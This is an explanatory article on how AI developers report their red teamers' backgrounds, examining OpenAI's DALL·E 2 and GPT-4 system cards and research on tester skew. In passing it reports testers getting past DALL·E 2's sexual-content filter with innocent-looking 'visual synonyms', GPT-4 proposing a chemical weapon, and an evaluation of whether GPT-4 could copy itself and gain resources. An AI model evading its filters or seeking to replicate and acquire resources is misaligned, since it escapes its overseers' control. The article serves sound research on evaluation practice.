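# What AI developers disclose about the backgrounds of their red teamers

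## System cards, red teamers and claims of coverage

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran on the model and the safeguards it added. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a paper on AI documentation, traces the format to the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to set out a model's intended use, its performance across different groups of people and its known limitations. System cards also cover the product built around the model, and *Policy Cards* (2025) describes them as summaries of risks, mitigations and performance for the deployed system. People use the two terms loosely, and Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 of these documents from nine developers, calls them all model cards. The same site puts the card for OpenAI's GPT-6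 Astra at about 28,000 words. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on training data, biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards.

Developers write their own system cards, so the party with the most to gain from a good result also decides how to report it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues note in *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of how evaluators write up their work on AI systems, that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence the reporting. Most readers cannot repeat the tests. Some are companies that build on another firm's model, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises them to review the system cards of third-party models. Others are government buyers. White House guidance requires federal agencies to request model, system or data cards from vendors of large language models, as the law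 firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. According to experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed, policymakers also read evaluation reports, but only at a high level; evaluators themselves make more use of them.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined cards for models whose parameters anyone can download. Their safety sections often consisted of general warnings, with no test protocol or observed failures that a reader could check.

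### Who does the red teaming

Much of a system card's evidence about harmful behaviour comes from red teaming, a structured search for harmful or faulty behaviour in an AI system, by people or by other models. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for groups that modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. These origins still influence the field. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues argue that the field still pictures a threat as a malicious person trying to break the system, which sidelines harms such as racial stereotypes or the marginalising of a dialect. A tester from outside the affected group is more likely to overlook such harms than a recipe for explosives.

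Developers freely combine internal, external, crowdsourced and automated red teaming. Internal red teamers work for the developer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on the company's practice, describes them as useful early on and where legal or commercial secrecy keeps outsiders away. External red teamers are people from outside the developer who receive access to look for harmful or faulty behaviour. They may be biologists, lawyers, people who know a region's politics, or employees of firms that sell red teaming. Crowdsourced red teaming brings in larger numbers of people through a paid-task platform, a live event or a public contest. Gray Swan, which runs such contests, gives a total of 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In automated red teaming, a model writes the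 attacks, and sometimes another model grades the answers.

The choice of red teamers affects which failures are found. Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and found that crowd workers on a time limit kept to risks where harmful answers were easy to elicit, which could leave harder areas untested. Hand-picked experts had more time and explored different risks in more depth. But *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can find failures across cultures and languages that expert testers do not anticipate.

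Automation allows more testing, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work, and it presented a training method meant to correct this. It also still matters who the human testers were. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses a model to generate many more prompts from those its red teamers write. If the red teamers never thought of a problem, the larger set may well lack it too.

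### A single test

Before testing begins, the developer picks the testers, decides which version of the model they will see and writes their instructions. Company staff generally set the first priorities, and outside testers then refine or broaden them. In each test, the tester chooses a topic, writes a prompt, judges the answer and files a report.

An invented example shows how a tester's background can affect each step. The Dutch word *pannenkoek* means "pancake" but is also a mild insult, roughly "silly fool". Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will help schoolchildren tease a classmate, and asks two testers to cover bullying. One grew up in Utrecht, and the other grew up in Ohio and knows no Dutch.

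Each tester has to turn "bullying" into something specific, probably starting from what they remember of the playground. The tester from Utrecht may think of *pannenkoek*, which would not occur to the tester from Ohio. Profession, as well as nationality, affects this step. In 22 interviews with people who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that a person's discipline shaped whether they treated the task as open exploration or as classification.

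The Dutch speaker then asks the chatbot, in Dutch, for a rhyme for the class group chat about Daan, the biggest *pannenkoek* in the school. The tester from Ohio could machine-translate an English prompt, but the translation of "write a rhyme calling Daan an idiot" would most likely use an ordinary Dutch word for idiot, which the model may have learned to refuse.

If the chatbot writes the rhyme, the tester from Ohio sees a joke about breakfast in the literal English translation and passes it. The tester from Utrecht recognizes an insult, but a feeble one, so local knowledge can lower a risk rating as well as raise it. Any good language model could explain the word to the tester from Ohio, but that tester would first have to suspect that it needed explaining.

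The tester finishes by writing a report, which Ahmad and colleagues say usually contains the prompt and the answer, a category, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level. The notes matter most here, because a company reviewer who reads no Dutch would otherwise not understand why a verse about pancakes was filed under bullying. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the answer violates it, which they can do only for examples that someone has reported.

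The evidence on how often background changes a judgement in practice is less clear than the invented case suggests. Researchers have studied the judging step by asking many people to rate the same texts. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, cites several studies in which race, gender and region influenced what raters found objectionable. However, *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found no significant difference in offensiveness ratings between men and women, or between levels of education. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed the same dataset and found seven effects that held up. Five were features of the text, such as vulgar or hateful words, and two were combinations of rater and text characteristics. No rater characteristic held up on its own. These two papers give reason not to assume that every skewed group of testers judges badly. But people who rate a comment for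 offensiveness can presumably understand it, whereas judging the pancake rhyme depends on whether the tester understands the word.

### What absent testers can and cannot affect

Tester composition means the testers' countries, languages, education, occupations and how they were recruited. A skew is a difference between the testers' composition and that of the people who use the system or are affected by it. OpenAI acknowledged a skew among its GPT-4 testers in 2023. How much a skew matters depends on which claim in the system card the testing has to support.

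If the sentence reports that testers found a failure, the skew hardly matters. Once the tester from Utrecht has the rhyme, the model has insulted Daan, whether or not anyone from Brazil or South Korea took part. Someone with access to the same version can run the prompt again. The group's composition may have influenced how serious the failure looked or which failures surfaced first.

A report that testers found no failure is much less reliable. It is evidence only to the extent that these testers would have found the failure if it existed. If no tester spoke Dutch, the entry for insults in Dutch would read "none found" whether the model produced them constantly or never. The entry therefore gives a reader who knows this no reason to change their mind about whether the model produces such insults.

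A coverage claim states or implies that testing searched a given range of risks, languages or users. "Testers examined harassment across many languages" would be an explicit claim. A developer can also imply coverage by printing a large number of testers next to a long list of topics. Such a claim can be wrong even when every individual test was sound, because it applies to the whole range, including any parts that no tester was equipped to examine. A reader who accepts the claim will assume that testers looked for any unreported risk within the range and didn't find it.

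So a reader who learns that certain people were missing from the red team should have less confidence in reports of no failure and in claims of coverage. How much less depends on facts about the testers that the developer has and the reader usually does not.

### The six composition fields

Feffer and colleagues surveyed red teaming in 2024 and found no standard procedure for reporting on it. They drew up questions for organisers, including how the team was chosen, how diverse it is and what blind spots its composition may produce. Six composition fields are most useful to someone reading a finished card: the number of testers, their places of origin and the share from each, the languages they used in testing, their education and occupation, how they were selected, and any stated effect on the findings. A card can contain all six and still describe poor testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026)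 warns about developers treating complete documentation as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

The number of testers limits how varied the group can be. Eight people are unlikely to include fluent speakers of thirty languages. A large group can still lack variety, so developers need to disclose the share of testers from each place, not just a list of places. A hundred testers from twenty countries could be five from each, or 81 from one country and one from each of the other nineteen. Country is also only a rough proxy for how testers perceive language. *D3CODE* (2024), a paper on cultural disagreement about offensive text, points out that these perceptions also depend on personal experience and individual psychology.

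Language needs its own entry because where testers come from does not show which languages they tested in. A tester born in Jakarta may have written every prompt in English, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most testing remains limited to English. Someone can also speak a language well without knowing what counts as an insult in a particular region where it is spoken. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), which collected stereotypes from around the world, required annotators to be proficient in the language and to live in the region. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers of frontier models to publish the languages a model supports, but that list does not show which languages it was tested in.

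Red teamers' education and occupation mostly affect which harms they think of. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most red teamers employed by developers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Developers and evaluators are more willing to publish credentials than biographies. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background, meaning their track record and their own standpoint. Privacy is a fair concern, and they suggest publishing the information anonymously and in aggregate to address it.

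How developers select red teamers determines who could have been in the group. An English-language call on a company's website, invitations to researchers the staff already know, and a task on a platform that admits only US residents will each produce a different set of people, even if the headcounts match. Selection can also affect independence, because a tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. Only three of the 20 reports gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contract terms, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline, not the evaluators.

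A developer can fill in the first five fields from its records, but the last, a stated effect on the findings, requires judgement. For example, a developer might judge that its results on harassment in Dutch are weak because few testers spoke Dutch. The developer is best placed to make this judgement because it has all the reports and can see which languages and topics produced almost none. If it doesn't state the effect, readers have to estimate it from the other five fields, and each blank field makes the estimate rougher.

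## What the DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 system cards said about their testers

OpenAI acknowledged in two system cards that its external red teamers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. The first, *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations* (April 2022), covers a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The second covers GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in March 2023, and is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

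OpenAI recruited testers in much the same way for both models. Staff identified areas where the model might cause harm, then looked for people who had done research or worked in those areas. This method would bring in many American academics even if nobody set out to hire them. Most experts on disinformation, for example, have been to university, and those a San Francisco company already knows of probably publish in English.

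### Twenty-three testers for DALL·E 2

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI has used external red teamers for its major releases since DALL·E 2 and made only preliminary risk assessments for two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that OpenAI invited 23 external researchers in February 2022. The system card followed in April, so the testers had at most about two months before OpenAI wrote up the first results.

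The red teamers found real problems in that time. Ahmad and colleagues describe how they got around the filter against sexual images with "visual synonyms", which are innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filter before release. Machine Learning Times reported that red teamers also concluded the model's pictures of people could be too biased for the public to see. So a group of highly educated testers with Western ties was able to find bias. But race and gender bias are well studied at American universities, and this group was more likely to look for them than for a caste stereotype or a regional slur.

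One of the testers' main suggestions was to release the model only to trusted users at first. OpenAI agreed, and Vox reported that the company initially gave access to about 400 people: employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and creatives. They could use it only for non-commercial purposes.

This small release makes the skew harder to assess, because DALL·E 2's first users probably resembled its testers fairly closely. But the user base soon grew. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that up to 1,000 people a week would join from a waiting list. Centific's *A Solution to DALL·E 2's AI Bias Problem* reported that "flight attendant" produced only women and that "a place of worship" could produce results with a Western slant. Such results could also affect people who had never used the model, such as a male flight attendant in Jakarta.

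### More than 50 experts for GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting external experts the same month. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* the company put their number at more than 50. It looked for researchers and industry professionals mainly in 13 fields:

- fairness, alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), and human-computer interaction
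- trust and safety, the industry's name for policing abuse on online services, and disinformation and misinformation
- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity
- economics, law, education and healthcare

OpenAI said it chose these fields mainly because some matched risks already observed in language models and other AI systems, and others were drawing more interest from users. None of the 13 fields is a language or a region. A specialist in Indonesian politics could have joined as a disinformation expert, but the list gave OpenAI no particular reason to look for one.

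If the experts were divided evenly, each field had about four people. In *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers, Murgia (2023) reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months. For 50 people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours, or at most about one person's working year.

There was a good case for choosing testers by field, rather than to represent the public, when looking for risks that take expertise to recognize. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had come up with a possible chemical weapon when he asked it to. Given access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found somewhere to make it. Fifty people chosen at random from around the world would almost certainly have missed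 this, and anyone who did find it could not have judged whether the chemistry was sound.

The external experts tested early versions of GPT-4, including some with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI described the versions with safeguards as precursors of the one it released, and reported that it tested the release version internally on March 10, 2023. Its disclosures about the external testers therefore don't cover the people who ran the March 10 test.

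### The admissions, clause by clause

#### Education and occupation

OpenAI said it chose the GPT-4 testers for their research or experience in the risk areas, and that this biased the group towards "specific educational and professional backgrounds". It gave the example of people with significant higher education or industry experience. That description could include people with industry experience but no higher education, such as a long-serving content moderator. Readers can't tell how many of them, if any, were in the group.

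The DALL·E 2 testers were also mostly highly educated, and Vox called them simply "researchers". Neither document breaks the group down by degree or job.

A footnote in the GPT-4 card extends "expert" to cover "lived experiences" as well as knowledge of a field. One tester with both was Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who specialises in toxic language from AI models and told Murgia, "I'm a queer person." Sap tried hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, at times posing as someone religious or from the American South, but the model pushed back. A table of testers by occupation and country would list Sap as an American academic, and readers could not tell from it why he thought of this test.

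#### Ties to the US, Canada and the UK

OpenAI wrote that participants "typically have ties to English-speaking, Western countries", and named the US, Canada and the UK as examples. "Typically" could mean 60% of the group or 95%. "Ties" is vaguer, since it could refer to a passport, a home, an employer or a degree. A Nigerian doctor who took a master's in Leeds and returned to practise in Kano would have a tie to the UK, but could also recognise a dangerous health rumour in Hausa. If the testers included several people like this, the sentence makes the group sound narrower than it was.

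OpenAI gave a cause for the educational bias but not for the geographical one. It used "therefore" to link the testers' education and professions to its choice of experts, but mentioned their countries in a separate sentence, connected to the first only by "also". Professional networks are one likely cause of the geographical bias. Another possibility is that a company may find it difficult to pay short-term contractors in some countries. The passage on GPT-4's testers doesn't mention pay, but most of the testers Murgia interviewed received about $100 an hour.

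For DALL·E 2, too, OpenAI acknowledged ties to English-speaking Western countries. Neither card shows how many testers came from any one country.

#### Academic communities and AI firms

OpenAI also thought its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that were ["top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms"]. This is the broadest part of the admission, because it concerns the list of risks as well as the people working through it. Staff drew up the list partly from problems that others had already observed, then recruited people who had studied those problems. This method gave OpenAI no experts to invite for a problem that nobody had studied.

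For example, adding a chemist from Utrecht would have improved the team's geographical spread, but would have done little to help it test for insults used by Dutch schoolchildren, such as the one in Daan's pancake rhyme. The chemist might well know the word, but would have spent those 10 to 40 hours on chemistry.

In the same passage OpenAI acknowledged that its selection had probably affected the testing itself, including how testers interpreted certain risks.

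### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The external team grew from 23 people for DALL·E 2 to over 50 for GPT-4. It also had more time, with about seven months between the start of recruitment for GPT-4 and its release. The team needed a wider range of expertise too, because specialists such as nuclear experts are more necessary for testing a model that answers technical questions than for testing an image generator. Ahmad and colleagues name the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power as priorities for GPT-4.

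The description of the testers' backgrounds stayed much the same, as one would expect given that OpenAI had enlarged the group without changing how it found people. A recruitment method that mostly reaches academics in three countries will mostly add more academics from those countries.

DALL·E 2 started with a few hundred hand-picked users, whereas GPT-4 went into ChatGPT, a product for the general public. The gap between testers and users was therefore probably wider at GPT-4's release, even if its testers were somewhat more varied than DALL·E 2's.

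OpenAI later created a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it would rely less on one-off selection before major releases. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed location and languages spoken, along with education, profession, gender and age, among the characteristics that might vary across the members of an ideal team. The DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 system cards mention testers' location only as a by-product of selecting them for other reasons.

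### The staff who monitored DALL·E 2

OpenAI separately admitted that the safety analysts who watched for misuse once people were using DALL·E 2 were "less well equipped to analyze content across international contexts", and that the same was true of some local contexts within the US. It said that the analysts were mainly in the US and that it hired them partly for their English. Centific, which reproduces OpenAI's statement, has an obvious interest in drawing attention to it because it sells the services of a multilingual workforce.

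The passage is more specific than the admission about the geography of GPT-4's testers. It gives the analysts' main location, a hiring criterion that helps explain the skew, and a type of work they would do less well as a result. OpenAI also wrote that members of the monitoring team had more experience with some harms than others, and agreed more about those harms.

Monitoring gives a second chance to catch what the red teamers missed. In May 2022 OpenAI reported that users had made more than three million images, and that human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged ones as violations of its rules. Reviewers were surely right not to confirm many of the others, since automatic filters often raise false alarms. But some pictures can be judged only by someone who knows what they mean locally.

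A second check helps most when the people doing it know different things from the people who did the first. OpenAI's red teamers and monitoring staff both leaned towards English speakers with ties to the West, so they were liable to miss some of the same things. Suppose a pupil in Utrecht asks DALL·E 2 for a boy with a pancake for a head to mock someone called Daan, since "pannenkoek" (pancake) is a Dutch insult for a stupid person. The red teamers never tried this prompt, and the filter would probably let it through. If the filter did flag it, an analyst in the US would see a harmless picture.

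### What the names in the GPT-4 card add

At the end of the GPT-4 card, OpenAI thanked 41 expert testers by name but didn't give their countries, employers or fields. The company had engaged more than 50 experts, so at least ten are missing from the list. The card gives no reason, though they may have preferred to stay anonymous. OpenAI also thanked 14 people for comments on drafts, including one of the listed testers. Adding the other 13 would bring the total to 54, but nothing indicates that OpenAI counted them among the more than 50 experts.

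Murgia's article gives an employer and a country for 14 testers, all of whom are on OpenAI's list. Nine worked in the US, two in Spain, one in the UK and one in Kenya. The article lists the remaining tester under both the US and Iran. Ten were at universities or colleges. The others were a lawyer, the co-founder of a video-editing company, a fellow at a foreign-policy think tank and the founder of a human rights nonprofit.

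This fits OpenAI's description reasonably well and also shows what the word "typically" left out. The two testers in Spain were at the same institute in Valencia, and two of the Americans were at Carnegie Mellon. Such pairs would be unsurprising if testers had recommended colleagues or OpenAI had approached whole research groups, but they don't prove that either happened.

These proportions can't be assumed to hold for the whole team. The 14 are the people who spoke to a British newspaper, and people at universities may be freer to do that than employees of a security firm. Neither the card nor the article gives the individual backgrounds of the other 27 named testers, or of those OpenAI did not name.

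A determined reader could probably identify most of the 27 by looking them up. But a profile found today may show a job that the person took after 2022, and an employer's country is not necessarily where someone grew up. Guessing from surnames would be even less reliable. The acknowledgements also don't show that any of the testing took place in Farsi, though Roya Pakzad, the founder of the nonprofit, tested GPT-4 in both English and Farsi. She told Murgia that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi.

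Names also don't show how much work each person did. Murgia identifies Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, as the only African tester, or 2% of the team of 50. If Gollo spent 10 hours on the model and everyone else spent 40, Africa's share of the testing time was about 0.5%. If Gollo spent 40 hours and everyone else spent 10, it was about 7.5%. Even in the second case, one person working for a week could hardly be expected to cover Lagos and Cairo as well as Nairobi.

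### The six composition fields for both models

The table combines OpenAI's disclosures with press reports. The two news articles strengthen the entry for the number of DALL·E 2 testers and provide the only information about a language other than English.

| Field | DALL·E 2 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | 23, according to Vox | More than 50, of whom OpenAI named 41 |
| Places of origin, with shares | Ties to English-speaking Western countries; no shares | "Typically" ties to countries such as the US, Canada and the UK; no shares |
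| Languages used in testing | No list | No list; Murgia reports one tester's use of English and Farsi |
| Education and occupation | Mostly highly educated; no breakdown | Higher education or industry experience, mainly in 13 fields; no breakdown |
| Method of selection | Research or work experience in risk areas that OpenAI had identified | The same, with recruitment from August 2022 |
| Stated effect on the findings | OpenAI presented the group's make-up as a limitation | Probable influence on which risks testers noticed and how they judged them |

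For both models, OpenAI gave the most detail about how it selected testers, although it left out how many people it approached and how many declined. It gave the least about which languages they used in testing. OpenAI machine-translated a multiple-choice exam into 26 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Icelandic, and published GPT-4's score in each, but it didn't disclose whether any red teamer had written to the model in Icelandic, for example.

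Neither system card gives the share of testers from each country. OpenAI could easily have supplied these figures for GPT-4, at least, because it paid most of the testers Murgia interviewed and so presumably had their addresses.

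## How OpenAI presented the skew as a limitation

OpenAI wrote that its selection of GPT-4 testers had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed politics, values and the model's default behaviour. It said the selection had probably also favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. OpenAI didn't estimate the size of these effects or say whether testers had rated particular dangers too high or too low. It also didn't link each effect to a part of the skew, so readers can't tell whether adding testers from Brazil would have helped more than adding testers without degrees.

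### How testers interpreted risks

To confirm the first effect, OpenAI would need people from different backgrounds to rate the same answers. Google DeepMind researchers ran this kind of test for *STAR*. They had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations, and at least two people rated each one on a four-point scale. If an attack targeted a particular race or gender, the raters usually belonged to the targeted group. The researchers also gave some of these conversations to outsiders, and 17% to both groups to compare their ratings. According to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), earlier research that matched testers to the targeted group found that members of the group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did.

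OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4, but one of its examples suggests what a comparison might have found. When someone asked an early version of the model who was getting married, it produced sentences about Lisa and Mark, who had met at college. OpenAI presented this as an example of bias about sexuality and marriage, because the model had defaulted to a man and a woman. It didn't mention the English names or the assumption that couples meet without their families' help. A tester from Hyderabad might have noticed those first. This is only weak evidence about the testers, since OpenAI's staff may have chosen the example and written the caption.

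The press coverage also quotes Boru Gollo, the lawyer in Nairobi, who told Murgia that GPT-4 at one point "acted like a white person talking to me". Other testers might not have noticed this in the same answer, but no published source indicates that OpenAI asked them to read it.

### How testers probed politics, values and default behaviour

Default behaviour is what a model does when the user leaves something open, as in the wedding example. The second effect concerns the questions that testers asked. OpenAI could confirm it by counting the political prompts about each country and comparing those counts with the testers' own countries. A better test would give two groups of testers the same instructions and the same number of hours. *STAR* used a similar design, assigning half of the attacks on each demographic group to members of that group and half to other people.

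Several of the prompts OpenAI printed have an American slant. One is a question to a supposed gun rights forum about where to buy unlicensed guns, and another is a request for Facebook posts to persuade women in San Francisco that abortion might be unsafe. But OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked its examples, and it didn't identify who wrote the prompts. It also reported preliminary results in which GPT-4 wrote text in several languages favouring autocratic governments, so at least some of the political testing went beyond American arguments.

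Roya Pakzad's tests fit the idea that background affects what people ask. Murgia reported that she looked for gender, racial and religious bias, and paid particular attention to head coverings. A tester who had never lived among arguments about headscarves would probably have been less likely to think of this. But one tester's choice of topic can't show how the whole group behaved.

### Which risks testers looked for

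The third effect is the hardest to confirm, because a list of tests can't reveal the tests nobody thought of. To confirm it, OpenAI would need a list of failures from another source, such as complaints from users after release.

*STAR* reports a comparison of this kind, though not for GPT-4. It sorts between 3,000 and 4,000 conversations from each of four sources into 20 themes. Three sources were red-teaming exercises: Anthropic's, one at the DEF CON hacker convention, and the paper's own. The fourth was a set of conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell under advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% or less in each red-teaming exercise. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of Anthropic's conversations and 0.4% of the flagged ones.

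So these red teams and users found very different problems. The testers' backgrounds may explain little of the difference, because each exercise gave its testers different instructions. User complaints are also skewed, because someone who asks for help with a crime and gets it has no reason to report the model.

OpenAI organized its findings for GPT-4 under 12 headings. One is "acceleration", the concern that competition between AI developers will lower safety standards and speed up progress. Another covers the possibility of a model seeking power. People at AI firms were certainly thinking about both. OpenAI gave worse service for speakers of some languages only a sentence, under a broader heading. This difference in coverage fits the third effect, but would also fit a careful judgement that power-seeking mattered more. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that its categories might favour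 some perspectives.

A red team can also miss risks in its members' own country. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which language models gave speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. An all-American team could easily miss this if it wrote every prompt in standard English.

### Where the admission appears

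OpenAI acknowledged the skew in its description of how it tested GPT-4, before the findings. No later section of the main text qualifies a finding based on who the testers were. For example, OpenAI wrote in the disinformation section that red teaming suggested GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, without adding that testers with ties to the US, Canada and the UK were better placed to judge propaganda aimed at those countries.

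OpenAI explained another limitation much better. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective. Alongside this result, OpenAI explained that the center had tested earlier versions of the model and hadn't been able to train them further for the task. It then listed the experiments needed to reliably judge the released model.

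The closest equivalent for geography is a footnote 16 pages after the admission, where OpenAI wrote that it had designed and tested its safeguards and measurements mostly in English and from a "US-centric point of view". It expected this to cause errors, such as classifying text as hateful when people in another culture would not see it that way. The footnote is more useful than the admission about the testers because it predicts a specific mistake. But it concerns the safeguards, and OpenAI didn't connect it to the red team, although it used red teamers' prompts to help train the model to refuse requests.

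OpenAI also proposed no remedy for the team's skewed make-up. In its closing recommendations, it encouraged developers to test safeguards in multiple languages and called for research into how the public could help decide what a model should do by default. Both would be worthwhile, but neither requires developers to change how they recruit red teamers.

### "Not a comprehensive evaluation" and "lived experiences"

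In the same part of the card, OpenAI called the red teaming very useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". This caveat is true, and is a good reason not to treat the card as a guarantee. But it applies to every test of a general-purpose model, even one by a perfectly representative team with unlimited time, so readers can't learn from it whether testing was thinner for nuclear weapons or for Kenyan politics.

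OpenAI's footnote counts "lived experiences" as expertise. If OpenAI recruited many testers on that basis, the group may have been less uniform than the company's admission suggests. But all 13 fields in its recruitment list are professional or academic, and it didn't say how many people it chose for any other reason. The *STAR* researchers used a similarly broad definition and explained how they applied it. Paid participants could describe their demographic background in a voluntary questionnaire, and the researchers matched raters to the groups targeted in the attacks.

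### OpenAI's 2024 white paper

In OpenAI's November 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues treat the make-up of a red team as something to decide at the start of testing. They say the members of an ideal team may differ in location and language, among other characteristics.

This is a limited commitment. The remark follows a statement that different models need different teams, so it may mean only that location matters more for some models than for others. The examples that follow are the subjects OpenAI prioritized for GPT-4 and, for the image generator DALL·E 3, misinformation and bias in pictures. Neither involves a tester's country or language.

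Later in the paper, Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations and risks of red teaming:

- Models change, so findings go out of date.
- Red teaming takes a lot of time and money.
- The work can harm the people who do it.
- Publicizing an attack can help others to copy it.
- Testers get early access, which may give them an unfair advantage in research or business.
- As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge their answers.

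The list doesn't include a skewed group of testers, although OpenAI had acknowledged this problem in two system cards. It mentions marginalized groups as people the work might hurt, but doesn't mention that they might be missing from the team. The last item, the need for more knowledgeable testers, could make the skew worse, since a developer will probably meet that need by hiring more people with advanced degrees.

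The white paper had already discussed team composition as a design choice, so OpenAI may have seen no reason to repeat it as a limitation. The paper also lists knowledge of regional politics and culture among the benefits of using outsiders. But a developer can choose a team carefully and still end up with a skewed one. The paper also leaves disclosure to the developer, which "might choose" to publish the testers' backgrounds.

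### The criticism from Feffer and colleagues

Ahmad and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey for the point that red teaming is no panacea. They don't discuss its argument that the choice of team skews which risks get investigated.

Feffer and colleagues based this argument partly on six exercises. Four each tested one company's model before or around its release: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's Claude 2. The fifth tested Claude 1, and the sixth was the DEF CON event, where the public attacked models from several companies. The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds, or other language models. They found problematic behaviour in all six exercises, and no developer cancelled a release as a result.

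The six cases show that different teams produced different findings, but they don't isolate the effect of the testers' backgrounds. Crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. An expert with half an hour might also have stuck to easy attacks. Feffer and colleagues note that none of the six gave a crowd open-ended instructions and plenty of resources, which would have helped to separate the effect of background from that of working conditions. For the claim that GPT-4's experts prioritized different risks, they cite OpenAI's own report, so their survey doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's admission.

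In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, offer some support from the history of social media. Platforms that first relied on their own employees to spot harmful content often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. But the researchers also acknowledge that nobody has clear empirical evidence of what commercial red teams neglect, because outsiders rarely get to study them.

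Six of the questions Feffer and colleagues wrote for organizers are about the people on the red team. The table lists them alongside what OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-4 card.

| Question from Feffer and colleagues | Answer in the GPT-4 card |
|---|---|
| What were the criteria for including or excluding people, and why? | Research or experience in chosen risk areas; no criteria for exclusion |
| How diverse is the team? | General statements about education and countries; nothing on age, gender or race |
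| How many members are internal and how many external? | More than 50 external experts; no number for internal testers |
| How is expertise distributed? | 13 fields, with no number for each |
| What biases or blind spots might the team have? | Three likely effects, but no specific blind spot |
| What incentives do members have? | Nothing about the testers' pay or other incentives |

OpenAI answered the first question fairly well and at least touched on four others. Feffer and colleagues want organizers to ask these questions before testing starts, while a developer can still recruit people to fill any gaps, but GPT-4 was already on sale by the time OpenAI published its answer about bias.

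### Why some testing needs specialists

One reply to this criticism is that dangerous fields need specialists, as Andrew White's work on chemical weapons and OpenAI's other weapons tests suggest. In the other tests, red teamers found that GPT-4 sometimes saved hours of research compared with ordinary search engines, without losing accuracy. They also found that its wrong answers often looked persuasive, so a layperson could have reported a useless recipe as a serious threat.

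This is a strong argument for the educational skew in those fields but a much weaker one for the geographical skew, because countries such as Brazil and South Korea also have chemists. OpenAI might have had legal or security reasons to prefer weapons experts from certain countries, but it didn't mention any. The argument also applies differently to politics and values, where specialists are often people who know a particular place.

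Organizations that advised the US government on red teaming disagreed about who should do it. In the public comments that Feffer and colleagues analysed, the Center for AI Safety wanted red teamers who represented a system's expected users, as well as people skilled at breaking models. Intel wanted to start with technical experts and professional red teamers, and add other specialists as needed. Google wanted external red teaming only where it was necessary and technically feasible. These positions are partly about cost. A developer could use specialists to test for weapons risks and a broader group to test for harassment or election rumours, but would have to pay for both.

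### Why the admission is better than silence

OpenAI also deserves some credit for raising the subject. Very few red-teaming reports describe the demographics of the people who judged the answers, according to *STAR*. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their expertise and background because this helps readers see what biases might affect the work. A reader of the GPT-4 card can at least suspect that testing was weaker outside a few English-speaking countries. If a competitor published nothing about its testers, the group might have been just as skewed, so the lack of disclosure would be no reason to trust that competitor more.

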